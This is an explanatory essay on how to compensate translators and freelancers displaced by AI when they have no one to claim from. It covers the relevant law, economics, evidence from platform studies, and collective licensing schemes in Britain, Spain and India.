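# Compensating people harmed by automation when no counterparty exists

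## Why some losses from automation have no one to pay for them

Compensation for automation is money for people who are displaced, meaning they lose work or income because a machine or an AI system now does the task. Some of them have someone to claim from, such as an employer who may owe them notice or severance pay. Many others have no counterparty, meaning a person or firm that owes them something under a contract or the law and that a court can make pay. Industries and legislatures have still raised money for such losses through collective licences for creative work, levies on blank tapes and copying devices, charges on new machines, and binding industry-wide agreements. Newer proposals would tax the use of AI or the revenue from it.

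### A translator looks for someone to claim from

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a freelance translator has six regular business clients and some agency work. Within a year, four of the clients move their manuals and contracts to an AI service, and the agency offers her only machine drafts to correct. AI translation is widely available. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, and a client can just as easily use DeepL, ChatGPT or Claude.

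A freelancer usually sells one job at a time, so a client who has paid for the work delivered has no duty to order more, even after years of steady orders. The Professional Interpreter's *Interpreters Who Remain Silent Out of Fear of Losing a Client* (2026) describes two conference interpreters who had worked for the same client for many years when they heard a rumour that it might move its events to an AI provider. The client would not have to dismiss anyone or break an agreement, only stop hiring them. A Japanese translator writes that freelancers are not employees and have to find their own work and set their own prices, in a post on whether cheap bulk work with AI is the way for translators to survive (*AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？*, 翻訳個人事業主の仕事, 2026).

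A translation agency or online platform owes a translator payment for the jobs she accepts. Unless its terms guarantee her a volume of work, it owes her no further jobs, and it can offer less for the next one. She can refuse the lower rate but has no way to insist on the old one. Chinese agencies have been cutting rates since 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters at a time, according to a report on the news site 虎嗅网, *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026). Written translation that once paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters now mostly pays 150 to 200.

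The translator has no contract with the AI company. She could sue it if it had persuaded a client to break a contract with her, but her clients broke none. If the company built its product unlawfully, for instance by copying books without permission, the owners of the books would have a claim, but she would still have none for her lost clients. English judges often cite the example of a courier firm that wins business because its riders speed and run red lights, which are offences but not wrongs against the slower rival. If the company copied her translations, she may have a copyright claim, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the unpaid use of creators' work as a harm distinct from displacement. The distinction matters because a translator would lose the same clients even if nobody had copied her work.

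The displaced worker has no insurer to turn to either. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) gives several reasons why markets do not fully insure workers against new technology. Workers could get low premiums only by buying insurance before anyone could see the technology coming; once the threat is visible, the premium is itself a heavy loss. Contracts are also hard to write for something nobody has invented yet. The natural sellers of this insurance are the people who expect to gain from the invention, and they know far more about it than the buyers. Finally, an innovator who had signed away all the gains in advance would have little reason to innovate.

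The translator could still seek compensation from the state. Many countries exclude the self-employed from unemployment insurance, so she would need another ground. The most obvious is that the state took her property, a claim American taxi companies have already tested. When Chicago let Uber compete under lighter rules, taxi owners argued that the city had taken their property without compensation. Judge Posner (2016), writing for a federal appeals court in *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago*, rejected the claim. The owners would have had a case if the city had confiscated their medallions, the licences that allow a car to work as a taxi. But a medallion gives its owner the right to run a taxi, not to stop others from carrying passengers, just as a coffee shop's licence does not allow its owner to close the tea shop next door. A Philadelphia judge followed this reasoning and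 refused to compensate medallion owners for their lost value, according to the Institute for Justice (2018), an advocacy group that had litigated the Chicago case. The translator's claim is weaker still, since she never held a licence like a medallion.

### Why competition is not a wrong

For six centuries, courts have refused to make people pay for losses they cause through legitimate competition. In the Schoolmaster Case of 1410, two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a newcomer whose rival school had forced down their fees, and lost. The Business Torts and Unfair Competition Handbook's *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims* cites that case for the privilege that American courts still give to legitimate competition. In England, even intending to harm a competitor is not enough to create liability. In 1889 the Court of Appeal found that a group of shipping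 firms owed nothing to a competitor they had deliberately driven out of the tea trade, because they had used no fraud, threats or violence. American courts have sometimes allowed claims when the motive was spite. In 1909 one let a barber sue a rich banker who had opened a rival shop to ruin him. A company that sells translation software to anyone who wants it is unlikely to be liable on that ground, because its aim is to make sales rather than to ruin a particular translator.

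John Stuart Mill argued on principle in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose out to competitors have no legal or moral right to be spared the loss, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, but Mill thought it better for everyone that people pursue their aims undeterred by this. Posner argued more practically that if old trades could keep out new ones, "Obsolescence would equal entitlement", and there would still be horses and buggies instead of taxis and slide rules instead of computers. His argument concerns a right to exclude newcomers, though. A right to some money from their gains would slow progress less, and how much less would depend on the size of the payment.

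Economists call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality, which is an effect on a third party through prices. When a client who paid 400 yuan for a page now pays 200, the translator's loss of 200 yuan is the client's gain. By contrast, a factory that poisons a river destroys fish, and they are gone no matter who bears the cost. In a textbook economy with a market for every good and every risk, gains and losses through prices cancel out, so many economists see no inefficiency in them to correct.

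The same habit of netting gains against losses underlies the usual test of whether a change is good for society, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts Kaldor's example, the repeal of the British tariffs on grain in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Kaldor considered whether the landowners should in fact get anything "a political question" on which an economist as such had little to say. If AI translation saves clients €30,000 and costs one translator €20,000, the change passes even if she receives nothing.

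Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists name a change that leaves nobody worse off, argued in 1894 that compensation matters only if somebody actually pays it (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou 1999). In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical fault in the test of whether winners could compensate losers. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass, because the winners from each could compensate the losers. Machine translation may well be such a change, since it brings much more translated text but fewer careful translations.

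*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses a model with two types of worker to work out what actually paying compensation would require. AI raises the wages of workers whose skills complement it and lowers the wages of those it can replace. Total output grows, so a tax on the first group can restore the second group's income to what it was before. But the gap between the two wages widens as AI spreads, and the tax has to take a growing share of the first group's earnings.

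### Whether to pay for market losses

The best argument for compensation is that nobody could buy insurance against these losses. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what people would have agreed to before they knew whether they would be innovators or workers. With perfect insurance markets, they would have insured themselves against a fall in the value of their skills, and the winners from an innovation would have paid the losers under contract. Compensation after the event does roughly what that contract would have done. On this view, it makes the economy more efficient, and people who call it interference are judging it only after the winners and losers are known. Workers also act rationally when they resist an innovation that makes them poorer, so innovators who want to avoid this resistance have a reason to share their gains.

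Mill objects to compensation on the grounds that the loser has no claim to it at all. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that taxes and transfers might waste so much output that workers would still end up worse off than before the innovation, although they think this unlikely if governments can also adjust other rules, such as patent terms. *The AI Layoff Trap (2026)*, which models firms that automate too much because each ignores how its automation reduces demand, adds that generous income replacement may give displaced workers less reason to retrain.

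Mill's objection does not really answer the insurance argument, which requires neither a wrongdoer nor a right against a competitor. A household can claim on its fire insurance without showing that someone else caused the fire. But the insurance argument applies well beyond AI. Someone choosing cover in advance would want it against any large fall in her earning power, and a translator who loses her clients to a cheaper human abroad needs the money just as much as one who loses them to AI. The argument therefore supports broad insurance better than it supports a fund that pays only the victims of AI. Justifying a special fund takes some further reason, perhaps that AI revenue is convenient to charge, or that the losses come too fast for ordinary social insurance. The objections about cost can only be settled by working out the figures for each scheme.

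### What a scheme consists of

Without a counterparty, a compensation scheme has to create a payer and then decide who can claim. Every such scheme has the same seven parts. The right-hand column shows these parts for an invented translators' fund.

| Part | What it settles | Invented translators' fund |
|---|---|---|
| Charge base | The thing on which the charge is counted | Yearly sales of AI translation in one country |
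| Rate | The charge per unit of the base | 5% of sales |
| Collector | Who bills the payers and chases them | The tax office |
| Fund | Where the money sits before it goes out | A separate account |
| Eligibility test | Who may receive money | Translators whose income has fallen by a third |
| Payout | How much each gets, in what form | An equal yearly sum |
| Governing body | Who sets and changes the rules | A board of translators, AI firms and officials |

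A tax on automation does not by itself compensate displaced workers, because the government decides separately who receives the revenue. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a tax on each automated task discourages automation equally wherever the revenue goes. If the government returns the revenue to firms, the displaced workers get nothing.

Administrability is how cheaply and reliably a scheme can measure its base, collect the money and pay it out. Sales are fairly easy to measure because firms already record them. The tax on automated tasks is harder to administer because the collector would have to observe how much each firm has automated, though records of AI purchases may help. The eligibility test can be the most expensive part, because somebody has to work out why a translator's income fell.

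A compensation scheme loses money both in collection and in payout. Collection leakage is money that is owed but never collected, because a payer avoids the charge, evades it or moves to activity the charge doesn't cover. For example, a client might buy translations from a provider abroad, or through a general AI subscription that nobody records as translation spending. Payout leakage is money that is collected but goes to administration or to people automation did not harm, such as a translator whose income fell because she took a year off.

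Capture occurs when an organised group steers a scheme's rules or money for its own benefit. AI firms on the board might win an exemption for their largest product, or established translators might write an eligibility test that only they can pass. The accounts don't list capture separately, so an outsider has to look for it in a narrow base, a low rate, high overheads or an odd list of recipients.

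One formula ties most of this together:

Payment per harmed person = B × r × c × (1 − a) × s ÷ N

B is the base, r is the rate, and c is the share of the money due that the collector brings in. a is the share of the money collected that is spent on administration, and s is the share of the fund's payouts that reaches people who were harmed. N is the number of people harmed, whether or not they apply.

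Suppose, using invented numbers, that sales of AI translation come to €10 million a year after buyers and sellers have adjusted to the charge. A 5% charge on those sales is €500,000. The tax office collects 80% of that, or €400,000, and administration takes 15% of what is collected, which leaves €340,000 to pay out. Three quarters of this, €255,000, reaches people who were harmed. If there are 300 of them, the average is €850 a year. But if 200 never hear of the fund and only 100 apply, those 100 get €2,550 each and the rest get nothing.

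The formula leaves out incidence, which is who ends up poorer because of the charge, regardless of who hands over the money. An AI firm that raises its prices by the full amount of the charge passes it on to its customers, who include translators. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports a figure from a talk by the dean of a translation school that 99.1% of professional translators in China now work together with machines. If each of the 300 spends €600 a year on AI tools and the provider adds 5% to the price, each pays €30 towards her own compensation, and the average gain drops to €820.

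Half the money in this example never reaches a harmed translator, but recovering all of it would still leave most of the loss uncompensated. With perfect collection, no overheads and no mistaken payments, the 300 translators would receive an average of €1,667 each, about 14% of a hypothetical €12,000 loss. The remaining gap exists because the base and the rate are too small for the number of people harmed. If 3,000 translators had lost work, the same fund would pay each of them €167.

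## What freelancers and gig workers have lost, and how far it can be traced to AI

A compensation fund needs to know how much people have lost and how much of the loss AI caused. The best records come from online platforms where clients hire freelancers by the job, because the platforms record every contract. These records don't cover drivers who compete with robotaxis, who lose fares rather than contracts. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance platform, through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, contracts for translation, the work most exposed to AI, fell by about 7% relative to contracts for work with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%.

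### How the comparison works

The method behind these figures is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that translators averaged ten contracts a year before ChatGPT and seven afterwards, while photographers went from ten to nine. A chatbot can't take photographs, so the photographers' loss of one contract is attributed to other changes, such as a weaker economy. Subtracting it from the translators' loss of three leaves two contracts as the estimated effect of AI. The estimate is only right if both groups' contracts would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before ChatGPT, and on Upwork they roughly did.

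Siddiq and Zhang compared 102 kinds of work instead of two. Each has an exposure score, which is the share of its tasks that a person using a language model could finish at least twice as fast at the same quality. Translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. The 7% comes from a straight line fitted through all 102 kinds of work, not from a direct count of translators' lost contracts.

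The estimate may well be too low. The researchers collected the profiles in March 2026, so they missed freelancers who had given up and closed their accounts. The scores also cover only language models, so graphic designers score zero even though image generators compete with them. If designers lost work too, the study partly compares translators with other people whom AI had harmed.

### Whether AI makes freelancers interchangeable

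Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether clients now see freelancers as more interchangeable. If anyone can produce decent text with AI, a client has less reason to pay extra for an experienced writer. They built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer gets from four parts of her profile: how she describes herself, her education and past jobs, her record on the platform, and her hourly rate. They ran the model with every combination of the four parts to work out how much each adds to the prediction. After ChatGPT, the combined importance of the first three fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. The fall is partly arithmetic, because the four parts have to add up to predicted demand, and demand fell. The increased importance of price is stronger evidence that clients see freelancers as more interchangeable,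 because it rose despite the fall in demand.

Work moved to cheaper freelancers. If price had come to matter more because clients saw a high rate as a sign of quality, work would have moved to expensive ones instead. In the final year, the lead of the more expensive half of freelancers over the cheaper half shrank by 7.9% more in the work most exposed to AI than in unexposed work. The lead of freelancers with strong profiles shrank by 10.3% more.

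This evidence is weaker than the evidence that contracts fell. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the kinds of work, about one shuffle in six gave an effect for strong profiles at least as large as the real scores did, and one in eight did so for price. Only 0.5% of shuffles did both. So AI has probably made freelancers more interchangeable, and those who spent years building a reputation have lost part of its value.

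### Where the clients' money went

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines spending by firms that were already buying from freelance platforms before ChatGPT. It uses payment records from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which handles cards and bill payments for businesses. The platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a freelance platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

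The firms that had relied most on the platforms cut this spending most. For each dollar they cut, they spent 3 cents more on AI, while firms in the next group down spent 30 cents more. The real cost of the switch is higher, because Stevens could not count Google's and Microsoft's AI products or the pay of staff who run the AI. The records are good evidence that money left the platforms, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. Firms that stand out for heavy spending in one quarter tend to spend less later anyway, and the heaviest users' spending was already out of line with the others' in late 2021. Some firms may also have kept their freelancers and started paying them directly.

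Even so, the 3 cents are a problem for a fund financed by a charge on AI. A 5% charge on the AI spending that replaced a freelancer would raise only 0.15 to 1.5 cents for each dollar the freelancer lost, so the fund would have to charge all AI spending, including the large part that replaced no freelancer. That base is much bigger. By 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to AI was over four times the highest share that went to freelance platforms at any point in Stevens's figures.

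### Early estimates and later ones

The first studies could only cover the months just after ChatGPT was released. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in text-heavy work, such as proofreading, with freelancers whose work the early tools barely affected. They report in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that the first group got 2% fewer contracts a month and earned 5% less, and that the freelancers with the best records lost the most. They found effects of the same size for image work after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

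Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% relative to more manual jobs, and postings for image creation by 17%, according to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), breaks down the first figure into falls of 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10% for engineering. Some postings never lead to a hire, so a 21% fall in postings need not mean that freelancers lost 21% of their work.

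Hui and his co-authors had only six to eight months of data, so clients might just have been experimenting with AI. The gap Siddiq and Zhang measured was still widening more than three years after the release, which suggests a more lasting change. (Their 7% can't be compared directly with the earlier 2%, because it compares the two ends of the exposure scale rather than two broad groups.) The platforms' own accounts for 2026 are consistent with this. Upwork had put the work most exposed to automation at about 10% of its volume, and in August it reported that this work was disappearing faster than it had expected, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. 中财网's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026) reports that Fiverr, a rival platform, lost 700,000 active buyers in a year, leaving 2.7 million. Fiverr's chief executive attributed the loss to AI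 doing simple jobs such as writing and translation.

These losses don't extend to the whole workforce. Clients can drop a freelancer between jobs, while employees have contracts and a mix of tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects of AI on workers in Denmark have stayed below 1%.

### Who gained

AI has also brought some freelancers more work. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared translators and web developers on one platform with similar freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT hardly affected. In the first ten months of 2023, translators took 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, while web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. The direction of both effects is much more reliable than their size. The earnings figures are rough because most freelancers in the data earned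 nothing in most months, and percentages calculated from logarithms become unreliable with so many zeros.

Qiao and colleagues explain the split with a model in which AI first makes workers faster and then, past a certain point, replaces them. They checked it against eleven more kinds of work. In some, freelancers gained from the first ChatGPT but lost from the next version, GPT-4. The reverse did not happen in any of them. If this pattern holds, some workers who benefit from AI now will later have losses to claim for, and a fund that fixed its list of harmed occupations in 2023 would leave them out.

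By 2026 the clearest gains were in work on AI itself. Freelancers with AI skills did $112 million of the $914 million of work done through Upwork in the third quarter, 55% more than they did a year earlier, according to Upwork (2026). Clients also hire people to improve machine translations and to turn AI-written code into working websites. Gains can be uneven within a growing field. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites a study in which demand rose for skilled machine-learning programmers and fell for beginners.

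### What else could have cost them the work

The business cycle is an obvious alternative explanation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that falling demand for exposed work is hard to interpret if economic shocks caused part of it. Difference-in-differences can remove the effect of a slump that hits everyone equally, but not one in which firms cut spending on marketing copy before bookkeeping, because that looks exactly like an effect of AI.

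Freelancers may also have lost clients because of changes in search traffic. PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026) reports that Google now sends Upwork fewer visitors, especially from searches that don't mention the company by name, and that Fiverr's chief executive speaks of a fundamental upheaval in internet search. Upwork attributes its decline to people now putting their questions to AI assistants. If Upwork is right, AI could cost a freelancer a client without doing any of the freelancer's work, and the client may have hired another human elsewhere.

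Freelancers also face more competition for each job. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) reports that after ChatGPT's release, fewer people offered to work in the affected fields, but demand fell further, so the average job drew more bids. When a translator in such a market keeps losing bids, the jobs are going to other translators.

Finally, freelancers use AI themselves. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes them as adopting it readily, both to deliver work and to learn new skills. If a freelancer bills by the hour and AI halves her hours, her income from that client halves too, even though she keeps the client. In a study of earnings, this is hard to tell apart from losing half her clients.

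Some of these causes have nothing to do with AI, and others are indirect effects of it. A fund would have to decide whether to compensate losses from those indirect effects.

### Why nobody can trace a particular lost job

A good study can show that AI reduced translators' work on average, but not which translators lost work because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 translators lose their biggest client in an ordinary year, and that 270 do in a year when AI spreads and nothing else changes. AI accounts for the extra 70. But all 270 can make the same claim, and the chance that AI caused any one translator's loss is about one in four. A court that asks whether AI more likely than not caused the loss would therefore reject every claim, including the 70 that are true. The 70 is also only a net figure, since AI might have caused 100 translators to lose their biggest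 client while helping 30 others keep theirs by making them faster.

Clients' records wouldn't be enough to identify which freelancers lost work to AI. A client who uses ChatGPT instead of hiring someone usually posts no job. If twenty people would have bid for it, each has lost roughly a one-in-twenty chance of getting it. Even a client who testified that AI replaced the job might be unable to name the person who lost it.

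In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, surveyed its members and other authors. More than a third of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026). However, people who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, and translators often know only that a client has stopped contacting them, not why.

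For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Of these, 21 used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 fell into both groups. One of them, Sajjad Hossain, said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. The price has since fallen to between one and three dollars, which he blamed first on newcomers who underbid, then on template sites such as Canva, and then on AI. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, told Hasan that clients offer her less and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." A client can get this discount without using AI. Jahan still does the work, so she is not displaced in the strict sense, but AI has cost her money. An eligibility test that required proof of displacement would probably exclude both Hossain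 and Jahan.

### Small losses in many countries

For most freelancers on these platforms, the average loss is small. Those in Siddiq and Zhang's data had about two contracts a quarter, so a 7% fall means losing roughly one contract every year or two. The translators in Qiao and colleagues' data took on work worth about $112 a month on average, so a 5% loss comes to less than $70 a year and a 30% loss to about $400. Two hours of an official's time to check a claim could easily cost as much as the smaller loss. Paying every translator the same amount would avoid the checking, but much of the money would go to people who had lost nothing, and someone who had lived on this work full-time would get a small fraction of her loss.

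Many of the losses are also partial. Hasan's interviewees described clients who now use AI to make the first draft, or 60 to 70% of a software project, and then pay a person for the rest. A freelancer who does this work still has clients and is not unemployed. Her loss is the difference between what she earns now and what she would have earned without AI, but she has no document showing what she would have earned.

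The platform that Qiao and colleagues studied serves freelancers and clients in more than 180 countries. Hasan's interviewees compete for clients in richer countries, and 18 of the 30 help to support their families. He found them through personal networks and Facebook groups, and most were students, so the interviews can't establish how common these losses are in Bangladesh, but they do show that people in poorer countries can bear them. When an American client stops buying logos from a designer in Dhaka and subscribes to a Californian company's AI service instead, the United States can tax that subscription. Neither the client nor the AI company is in Bangladesh, and an American fund for American workers would pay the designer nothing.

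## Collective licensing societies

A translator with no claim for her lost clients may still hold the copyright in published translations that AI companies have copied. If so, the companies needed either her permission or a legal exception to copy them. No AI company will negotiate with millions of authors one by one, and hardly any author could afford to negotiate with an AI company. Collective management organisations, usually called collecting societies, address this kind of problem by licensing many owners' works at once, collecting the fees and sharing them out. French composers founded an early one, SACEM, in 1851, because no composer could collect fees from every café that played his songs.

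### How one fee reaches an author

In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences to copy from books, journals and magazines. A law firm might pay it £1,000 for a one-year licence (an invented figure).

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) needs mandates from rightsholders before it can sell licences. An author joins the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) and authorises it to license certain uses of her work, and publishers do the same with their own society, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS). The CLA can then offer a blanket licence, which covers every work in the repertoire for one fee. A firm with this licence doesn't have to ask before copying an article or report what it copied each time. The fee is set by a tariff, typically a rate per employee, so it depends on the firm's size and has little to do with how much the firm copies.

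Societies still have to work out whose articles the firm copied. Logging every page would cost more than the licence, so they survey a sample of licensees and scale up the results. If the sample contains 900 copied pages and 9 came from one translator's article, she gets 1% of the authors' money. If the CLA had surveyed a different firm, she might have got nothing.

If the CLA keeps 10% of the £1,000 fee for its costs, £900 is left, and an even split gives authors and publishers £450 each. If ALCS also keeps 10% for its costs, the authors share £405. The translator's 1% is then £4.05, even though the fee was paid in full.

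Large music societies do better than this because streaming services and broadcasters report electronically what they play. PRS for Music, the British society for songwriters and music publishers, collected about £1.15 billion in 2024 and paid out about £1.02 billion. ASCAP, an American counterpart, collected about $1.84 billion that year and paid out about $1.70 billion. The differences include money paid out the following year as well as costs, which are normally around a tenth of collections for societies of this size. A new society with many small payments and poor usage data would probably spend a larger share.

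Licensing societies cannot always identify the people they owe. In 2021 music streaming services gave the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which Congress had created to license songs for streaming in the United States, $424 million in royalties that they owed but had not matched to a songwriter or publisher. The collective must by law look for the owners. After a holding period, it may distribute what is left among the known owners in proportion to their market share, so the largest publishers gain most when a small songwriter cannot be found. A 2014 EU directive generally requires European societies to pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the money. If they still haven't found the owner three years after the end of that year, they may treat the money as undistributable.

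The money that does reach members is divided very unequally. When Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission examined the performing rights society in the 1990s, the top 9% or so of its writers received about four-fifths of the money, and more than half of those paid got less than £100 a year. The figures are old, but societies still divide money mostly by use, and a few works account for most of the use.

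### The publishers' share at VG Wort

A society's board can also decide to pay someone other than the author. VG Wort, the German society for writers and publishers, collects levies on copying devices, among other things. For decades its distribution plan gave publishers a fixed share, commonly 30% for fiction and half for academic texts. Publishers sat on the bodies that approved the plan. Martin Vogel, an academic author and copyright lawyer, sued, and in April 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed that the society could pay only people who had entrusted it with rights or claims. Publishers had no right of their own to the levy money, so VG Wort had to ask them to return several years of payments.

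After the court stopped publishers from taking a share, the German parliament responded within months with a law that let authors agree, after publication, to share with their publisher. The EU's 2019 copyright directive then allowed member states to give publishers a share again. Germany did so in 2021, restoring most of the old practice but with a better split for authors, who get at least two-thirds by default. Publishers have a fair argument that they invest in the books people copy. Agencies and platforms could argue much the same about translations, so a fund for displaced translators would face the same pressure to give them a share.

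### Three kinds of licence

Societies can license only the works that somebody has put in their hands, unless a law extends their reach.

| Form | Whose works it covers | How an author refuses | Example for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Those of owners who have joined | She doesn't join | The CLA's planned licence |
| Extended | Also those of non-members in the same field | She opts out | Spain's withdrawn decree |
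| Mandatory | Those of every owner in the field | She can't | India's proposal |

The mandatory form comes in two versions. Under mandatory collective management, only the society may exercise the right, but it can still refuse to license a user. Under a statutory licence, the law gives permission and the society only collects payment. India has proposed a statutory licence.

### Britain's opt-in licence

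The CLA announced that it would launch a Generative AI Training Licence in the third quarter of 2025. Its two member societies had agreed in April 2025 to a licence for text that covered training and fine-tuning models, as well as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. The licence was meant for copyright owners who cannot negotiate their own deals, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The CLA missed its 2025 launch date and was still working towards a launch in 2026 after the government published the results of its consultation on copyright and AI.

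Buyers and sellers have little information on which to base a tariff. Pinsent Masons quotes Lisa Nandy, the British culture secretary, as saying that without a marketplace for such content "there is no agreed price". AI developers buy content mostly from owners large enough to sell it themselves. The CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a UK parliamentary committee that the direct deals were between larger AI developers and larger publishers and media organisations. The British Film Institute counted more than 79 such agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

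This leaves a voluntary licence with the works that developers want least, or have so far not bought. Authors have to hear of the licence and join, and those with the least time and knowledge are the least likely to do so. The licence protects developers from lawsuits only over works in the society's repertoire. Swedish and American societies have also launched AI licences, but collective licences for AI training were still rare when the Council of the EU questioned member states in 2025.

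A developer also needs a reason to pay. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* calls it optimistic at best to rely on voluntary collective licences without addressing the unequal power of the two sides. If a company has already trained on the works and faces little legal risk, a society has little leverage over it. Better disclosure of training data might help, since an owner who can prove the copying can sue. The tariff a society can get will therefore depend largely on what courts decide about unlicensed training.

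The CLA already licenses a smaller use of AI. Since May 2025, its new and renewed licences for companies and public bodies have covered employees who put copyright material into AI tools as prompts, subject to conditions. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) describes these as constraints on what employees may do with the results. The employer pays through a licence that the CLA was already selling, which makes the scheme cheap to administer, but it brings in nothing from the companies that trained the tools.

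### Spain's extended licence

An extended licence is meant to cover works missing from a society's repertoire. A society that represents enough authors in a field negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to authors who never joined, unless they opt out. The society owes these authors their share too. European law allows this where getting permission from each owner would be "typically onerous and impractical", which fairly describes AI training.

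Spain was the first EU country to try collective licensing for generative AI. The government published a draft royal decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations, according to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. Under the draft, a developer would have had ten working days to stop using the works of an author who opted out. The draft did not explain how a developer could do that with a model it had already trained. A model's parameters mix the influence of millions of texts, so reliably removing one author's influence may require retraining the model from scratch.

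A national licence of this kind also conflicts with an existing exception in EU law. Companies may copy works for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved her rights in a suitable form. Many lawyers think this covers AI training, though the point is contested. If it does, developers have a reason to buy licences only for work by translators who have reserved their rights. The extended licence would cover that work too, so translators who had already refused would have to opt out a second time to avoid being licensed against their will.

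Even a well-designed Spanish licence would have covered only Spain. A developer serving the whole EU would need up to 27 national licences, and might pay again for works it had licensed directly. An EU-wide law would reduce some of the problems, but the EU would have to rewrite the text and data mining exception to introduce one.

### India's licence without an opt-out

On 8 December 2025, India's department for industry and internal trade published the most complete plan so far. Its committee proposed that AI developers should be allowed to train on any copyright work they can lawfully access, and that owners should have a right to be paid but could not refuse the use. As BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains, the royalty would be a percentage of a developer's global revenue from AI systems trained on copyright works. A government-appointed committee would set the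 rate, which courts could review. Developers already earning revenue from models trained on these works would also owe royalties retroactively.

A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Its members would be copyright societies, one for each class of work, and each would pay the owners in its class. An author could be paid without joining a society, but only if she registered her works.

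In theory, India's proposal solves most of the difficulties of the British and Spanish schemes. A developer needs only one licence, which covers the complete repertoire, and nobody has to measure how much training took place. The charge is based on revenue, which companies already record. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) notes that the charge has moved from permission to train towards the money a model earns in use, a change Open Future had itself proposed.

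Some developers may still avoid paying. India's copyright law applies only to acts in India, and the copying takes place on the servers where a developer gathers and processes its data. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* argues that a company could train abroad, sell the finished model to Indians and owe nothing. Parliament could prevent this by charging every company that sells AI in India, wherever it trained. But the charge would then look much more like a tax on AI revenue, because it would no longer be the price of a licence to copy.

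Paying out the money is a bigger problem. Each society would have to check who wrote what, remove duplicates and trace bank details for people who had never been its members. If, to use invented numbers, the collective raised ₹10 billion a year and five million people registered, an equal division would give each of them ₹2,000 before costs. A division by value would give some of them a useful sum, but there is no accepted way to measure how much a given poem contributed to a language model. Reddy (2026), in *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, expects much of the money to end up unclaimed and the rest to favour established artists and their intermediaries. He also cites an Indian labour welfare fund in which ₹5,200 crore (₹52 billion) had built up without reaching workers. Reddy is not neutral, since he would prefer an exception for AI training with an opt-out, and his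 alternative would pay nothing to authors who failed to opt out, but his doubts about verification still hold.

Lyricists and composers in India complained for years that music companies ran the society meant to represent them and kept their royalties. In 2012 Parliament amended the Copyright Act to give authors and other owners equal numbers on each society's governing body, and to stop the author of a song used in a film from signing away her share of certain royalties. The AI collective would depend on the same kind of society, but the 2012 rules would do little for a writer in a field that has no working society.

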